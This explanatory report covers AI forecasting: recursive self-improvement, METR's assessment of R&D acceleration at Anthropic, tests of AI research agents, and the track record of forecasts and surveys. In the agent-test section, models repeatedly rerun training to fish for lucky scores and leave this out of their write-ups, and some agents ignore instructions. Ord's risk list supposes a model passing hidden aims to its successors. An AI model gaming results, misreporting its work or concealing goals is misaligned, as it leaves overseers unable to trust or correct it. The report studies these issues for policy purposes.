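Past trends in AI come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over a growing share of that work, the next steps could take much less time than earlier ones did, and a forecast that extends the old rate would then give a date that is too late. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much AI already speeds up research, and whether faster research will produce AI that speeds it up further.

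### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement works as a cycle:

1. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and analyze results.
2. With this help, its researchers discover better training methods sooner.
3. The company uses those methods to train a more capable model than the same chips could have produced before.
4. The new model takes on more of the research, and the cycle starts again.

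Until recently, AI progress depended mainly on researchers and chips, which grew at fairly steady rates, so it was reasonable to expect steady progress. When AI speeds up AI research, progress also increases one of its own inputs. Progress might then accelerate, settle at a faster rate or slow down. We can't tell which from old data, because AI contributed too little to research in those years for the effect to appear.

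Suppose AI does all the research and the company has a fixed number of chips. When a new method doubles efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

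If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, r is above 1 and progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The table's figures are for a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Time for each new doubling | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter than the last | 17 months |
| 1 | The same as the last | 30 months |
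| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 59 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 186 months |

Researchers call a long run of ever-faster doublings an intelligence explosion. Nobody has measured r well enough to say whether one would happen. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate depends on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize.

### Brakes on the cycle

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

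rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. With the same chips, doubling the labor speeds up progress only 1.46 times, and ten times the labor speeds it up about 3.5 times. This also raises the threshold for an explosion: if the supply of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The threshold would be lower if better methods also made experiments need less computing power.

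Training takes time as well. If a company spends three months devising methods and three months training a model, instantaneous research would only halve the cycle. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model with shorter training runs.

Harder problems are already included in r, but they also make a faster pace difficult to maintain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a company that doubles its pace also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast. Its human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to hold the new pace.

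Any part of research that AI cannot speed up limits the whole. The rule for this, Amdahl's law, is:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that share goes. If AI does half the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.98 times as fast, because the other half is a bottleneck. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect a small overall gain if many such bottlenecks remain. They suggest that collecting data from real-world experiments could be one, and that others may be invisible until they start to block progress.

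### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the cycle so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

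METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

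The ratio varied with the method, from 1.1 (barely an acceleration) to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also lists an unusually slow baseline as a possible source of error, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

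AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of it, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that causes other than AI help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April and credited reasoning models.

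Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that finding either.

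METR does not always find acceleration, and several of its published results cast doubt on claims of large AI speedups. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR needs companies' consent for future access, which gives it some reason to be gentle with them.

According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress," which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's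 models had crossed its early-warning threshold by July 15, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, a disagreement over whether progress has doubled could become a legal dispute.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is close to 2^0.8, the speedup if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes far more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because staff supply only some of the inputs. Cotra makes this argument, which readers can work through using the growth rates that Epoch AI and Bengio and colleagues report.

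At those rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, progress 1.7 times as fast requires growth of 15^1.7, or about 100-fold a year. Training compute still supplies a factor of 5, so methods must supply a factor of 20 instead of 3, which is 2.7 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

Labor is also only one input to better methods. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute follows its earlier trend, labor has to rise by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra uses rounder numbers and gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because the easiest discoveries have already been made. A tenfold increase would be like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, although earlier studies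 found that people judge such gains badly.

By Amdahl's law, a sevenfold speedup means AI has eliminated at least 86% of the time the same work used to take. That is possible if people now spend most of their time on decisions and leave nearly everything else to AI, but this condition is demanding enough to cast some doubt on the 1.7.

Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. If labor and experiment compute grew by the same factor, labor would account for only 55% of the gain in Greenblatt's formula, and AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to about 44%. Tadepalli concludes that the true share is below half, and that this favors regulations that restrict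 research compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips largely from Anthropic's incentives. And if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers faster, AI would still be an indirect cause of the gain from those chips.

### The forecast revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project published its revision five days after METR's assessment. In August it had forecast mainly from programmers' uplift. In November it turned to the superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Its methods gave these dates:

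| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
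| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that assumes software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 (median) |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. All the authors now think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

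The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Several methods use Anthropic's data, and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the revision. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors.

They also admit that their own model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had also expected less, only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

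A surprise that large can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose the prior chance of such an acceleration was 4%, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when it was not real, its report raises the chance that the acceleration is real to only 25%. If false reports happen 2% of the time, the chance rises to 63%. These error rates are invented, but they show that how much the chance should rise depends heavily on trust in METR's judgment about evidence that Anthropic redacted.

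Keeping only the matching runs is also a problem because the full model can reproduce a 1.7-fold acceleration mostly by assuming that AI already has good research taste, and outside tests have found the opposite. In the median case, the model assumes taste as good as a typical human researcher's.

Forecasting an early date is also different from forecasting an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised strongly toward an early date but only moderately toward an explosion, and still considers an explosion "far from inevitable." A near doubling of speed rules out the view that scarce compute would stop any large gain from extra labor, but compute could still run short later, and some important methods may appear only when developers train at larger scale.

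### Tests in which AI failed at research

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The recent method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, was published too late for either model to have seen it in training.

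On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable's technique produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing. A company using such agents would need people to check everything.

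Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, so their task was mostly to carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, which suggests that models struggle not only to invent ideas but also to carry them out. Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

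Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

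The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions much like the human authors', then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also ignored instructions, including limits on paper length. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures.

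Two papers are a small sample, since an agent that could answer half of such questions well would still fail on both a quarter of the time. If agents failed on 20 papers in a row, a success rate above about 14% would be unlikely. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate and say they sought collaborators who did not all share it.

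Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI with time horizons that forecasters estimate from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

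These findings do not directly contradict METR, which also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. An AI assistant can save a researcher months of work even if it cannot choose a good project. METR also had access to data on Anthropic's unreleased models, which may be better than the models in the two tests. But the tests are evidence against assuming that AI will soon take over the judgments that people still make.

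### Why a temporary acceleration would still matter

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks self-improvement probably will not cause an explosion. In an interview recorded in July 2026, before METR's assessment, Ord pointed out that AI is taking over coding and simple experiments first, and that these may not be what limits progress. People also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice conceptual problems and invent new designs. Ord asks whether progress mostly requires "hill climbing", which means making many small changes and keeping those that raise a score, or rare creative ideas that AI has not shown it can produce. Even if AI had every human research skill, the problems might get harder faster than it improved, which would mean r below 1 in the formula above.

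METR's estimate, if accurate, suggests that help with the routine parts of research speeds up progress more than one might expect from this argument. It does not show that such help can keep speeding up progress once judgment becomes the main constraint.

Ord nevertheless considers an explosion credible, and thinks that even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous in four ways:

- AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, so companies would reach each level of capability less prepared.
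- A model with hidden aims could preserve them in the successor it helps design, and so compromise every later model.
- If five years of progress took place in one, society could miss the smaller accidents that normally prompt regulation.
- A company one year ahead could suddenly be many years ahead by the old measure, which would concentrate power and make rivals take more risks.

Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than 100. He concludes that governments should prepare for an early arrival and build institutions that take years to develop. He supports a moratorium on superintelligence. A legislature can accept much of this reasoning without believing in an intelligence explosion. If the pace of AI progress doubled, the 23 months that California needed to bring its first binding duty into force would see nearly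 four years of progress at the old pace.

### Measurements that would tell the two views apart

If AI progress speeds up further AI progress, Anthropic's pace should keep rising during 2027, from two times the old rate toward three or four, without a matching increase in compute for experiments. If the limits on this feedback are strong, the pace should stay near two times the old rate or fall as easy discoveries run out. To measure the pace, evaluators would need access to unreleased models and new benchmarks that the best models have not saturated. According to Mowshowitz, including internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

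A company could measure the effect of scarce chips directly by randomly assigning comparable projects to teams with different amounts of AI help and computing power. If Greenblatt's formula is right, doubling the labor with the same chips should produce 46% more progress. A gain of only 5% would suggest that an explosion would stall unless the company could obtain many more chips. Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. To estimate r, companies would have to record how much research effort each new gain in efficiency took.

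Repeating the tests by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues on each new generation of models would show whether the models' judgment is improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models. To pass, an agent should need to report its results honestly as well as score well, because exaggerated results shift work to the people who check them.

Companies could also track how much of the research AI does. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By Amdahl's law, automating half of the working time can at most double researchers' speed, so AI would reach that threshold well before people became unnecessary. Companies would have to weight tasks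 by the time they take, because AI could automate 50 of 60 tasks while the other ten still took up most of researchers' time.

Sarma and colleagues call this the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains, but warn that a company may not want to be the only one publishing such figures, for fear of competitors and regulators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress use its subpoena power, which outside forecasters lack, on Anthropic. This could give lawmakers the evidence missing from METR's public report. It would be most useful to learn how much experiment compute has grown since October 2025 and why AI's share was put at 80%, because Tadepalli's objection depends on both.

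## Checking forecasts against what happened

A committee that hears a confident prediction about AI can ask how earlier ones turned out. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress by a lot, but in the past few years most have expected models to improve more slowly than they did.

### How to grade a forecast

Anyone can grade a forecast once its question resolves, meaning that the event has happened or the deadline has passed, and an agreed source gives the answer. This can take years. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from the prediction platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

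If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast wasn't necessarily bad. Graders therefore look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Small samples can mislead. Even if a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time.

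Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the rainy days from the dry ones:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21. One who says 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry day scores 0.01. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for a forecast that contains no information.

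Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, and that most past predictions of it were informal and vague. They cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, which found that the dates experts predicted looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

The record on AGI is also lopsided because, until AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong. We know that someone who predicted it for 2025 was wrong, but we can't yet tell whether 2090 is too late. A list of failed predictions would therefore suggest that forecasters expect AGI too soon, even if it were a year away. Graders have to use questions that will be settled sooner and hope that skill at those carries over to AGI.

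### Predictions that came too early

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed in 1978, or for decades afterward.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. He based this conclusion about the whole occupation on a forecast about one of its tasks, reading scans. Software has since matched specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

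*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, lists Hinton's prediction as one of four misses among five settled forecasts. The other three misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so we can't infer much about forecasters in general from its 20% success rate.

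Amodei's prediction also shows why the wording of a question matters. In March 2025, he said AI might be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. People still argue about whether he meant all code or only his own company's, so a grader could call the prediction a miss or a near hit.

### Tournaments that progress overtook

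The most careful scoring comes from a tournament held in 2022, in which 169 people forecast technological progress and threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with what happened. On four AI questions, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

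| Result that AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would score. The same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so the table is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

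Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Although they underestimated some technologies, they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50.

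Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions suited these rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

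Newer forecasts have gone out of date even faster. In a later survey of experts, the median forecast was that the best model would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed.

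The same panel forecast METR's time horizon in April and May 2026, this time at an 80% success rate. The best model then had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

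The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, slightly longer than in METR's trend since 2019 and much longer than in its trend since 2023. Extending the more recent trend would have produced a forecast of nearly six hours, which was closer than the panel's, although in April nobody could be sure that the trend would continue.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes mistakenly placing many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the previous year's faster growth would last. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

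The largest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

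Todd finds that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when leaders promised something in six months, readers should have expected it to take 6 to 18 months. His assessment is more favorable to them than the AI Forecast Ledger's tally, partly because the tally counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the conclusion. But he lists his own misses, and he notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

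### A survey with errors in both directions

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. The 421 respondents mostly came from its own readers and followers on social media, and half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. If anyone was going to exaggerate, they were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

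| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
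| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group did well on two benchmarks, overestimated one and underestimated two. Its forecasts of what happened outside the tests were worse. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given $19 billion, which was still too low.

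The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. They put the chance at 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could give meaningful help with such weapons to people with only basic training. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which is a risk when a question depends on a company's own ratings.

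Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much danger they saw by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecast for the following year, but so far it is only weak evidence for their view of superintelligence.

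### The grades for AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all programming at a leading company at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its many dated figures made it unusually easy to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

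A pace of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. One simple way to calculate the pace is to divide the predicted time for a change by the actual time. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading AI company would reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about one-third.

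The way Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results could move the grade from 58% to 84%. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

Some of the individual grades also involved judgment:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
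- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.
- AI's help with research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025.

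The grade rose as more data came in. A note added to the post in July put the pace at about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario had coding fully automated 21 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until December 2027, while at 90% it would take 23 months, until March 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the real dates to be later than this arithmetic suggests, because they thought growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would slow.

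They graded their own forecasts. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and result, so others can check the calculations, but they chose how to resolve the unclear cases and which average to emphasize. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the 70% to 90% figure from them, so his assessment is not independent. His revenue comparison is more independent. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

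The grades also cover the least dramatic part of the scenario, which could be right about benchmarks and revenue in 2025 and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion in 2027. Todd adds that the scenario described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, and that those events came earlier than their median dates, so progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace is roughly what they should have expected.

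### What surveys of AI researchers found

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. It asked about two milestones that sound almost the same. "High-level machine intelligence" means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues give the median dates:

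| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey's instructions for both milestones were to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, people imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and few check their two answers against each other.

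Question wording affects forecasts even for a single milestone. Some respondents estimated how likely the milestone was by certain years, while others named the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move the median by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023.

The published dates also depend on how the responses are analysed. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves into one, and that both steps require judgment. So 2047 is the middle of a wide range of opinion, and a legislature should not treat it as a date researchers agree on.

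The shifts between the two surveys are better evidence than the dates themselves, because the wording was the same in both years. The larger sample in 2023 probably did not cause the shifts either, since researchers from the newly added venues held similar views to the rest. ChatGPT appeared between the surveys, and many researchers evidently concluded that they had underestimated the pace of progress. Metaculus forecasts for AGI also moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its questions set a lower bar for AGI.

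The December 2024 survey that produced the 2054 date for mathematics was the fourth in Grace's series. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, counting only work that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while superforecasters said 2047.

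The "2050" in this survey assumes that the event happens this century, and quoting it without that condition makes the forecast look earlier than it is. If there is a one-in-five chance that the event doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the published figures puts that at about 2057. The panel also expected models to take seven more months to reach a time horizon that METR announced during the survey, which is some reason to think its later dates are too late as well.

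### Three forecasters with the same evidence

Even people who work together closely can disagree by decades. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model and the same data to forecast the automated coder, and each then chose his own inputs and adjustments:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
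| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agreed on how soon it could happen. The dates by which they gave it a 10% chance were five months apart, their median dates were 26 months apart, and their 90% dates were more than 40 years apart. They disagreed mainly about how long it could take if it did not happen soon. Kokotajlo thought that almost any remaining obstacle would be overcome by 2030, while Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that some obstacle would last for more than 40 years.

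A legislature considering a law that would start in January 2029 could use these forecasts directly. Halstead gave even odds that the automated coder would exist by then, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not, and Lifland thought it less likely than not, but none of them thought the chance small enough to ignore. The ranges were less stable than their width suggests, since by November Lifland and colleagues all expected an even more capable system, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

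### Combining forecasts

Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out. It helps much less when they share data or assumptions. For forecasters of equal skill, the number of independent opinions that a group is worth is:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten forecasters count as ten independent opinions. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 1.8, and adding more forecasters can never bring the total above two. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of advanced AI, but it is probably high. For example, METR's time horizons appear in the AI Futures Project's model, the Forecasting Research Institute's questions and Todd's scoring. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, all three are affected.

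An analyst should therefore look for sources that would be wrong for different reasons. If a survey of researchers, a trend in chip production and a trial of agents in ordinary offices all suggest similar dates, that is stronger evidence than agreement among three projections from the same chart. If the sources conflict, the analyst should find out why before averaging them.

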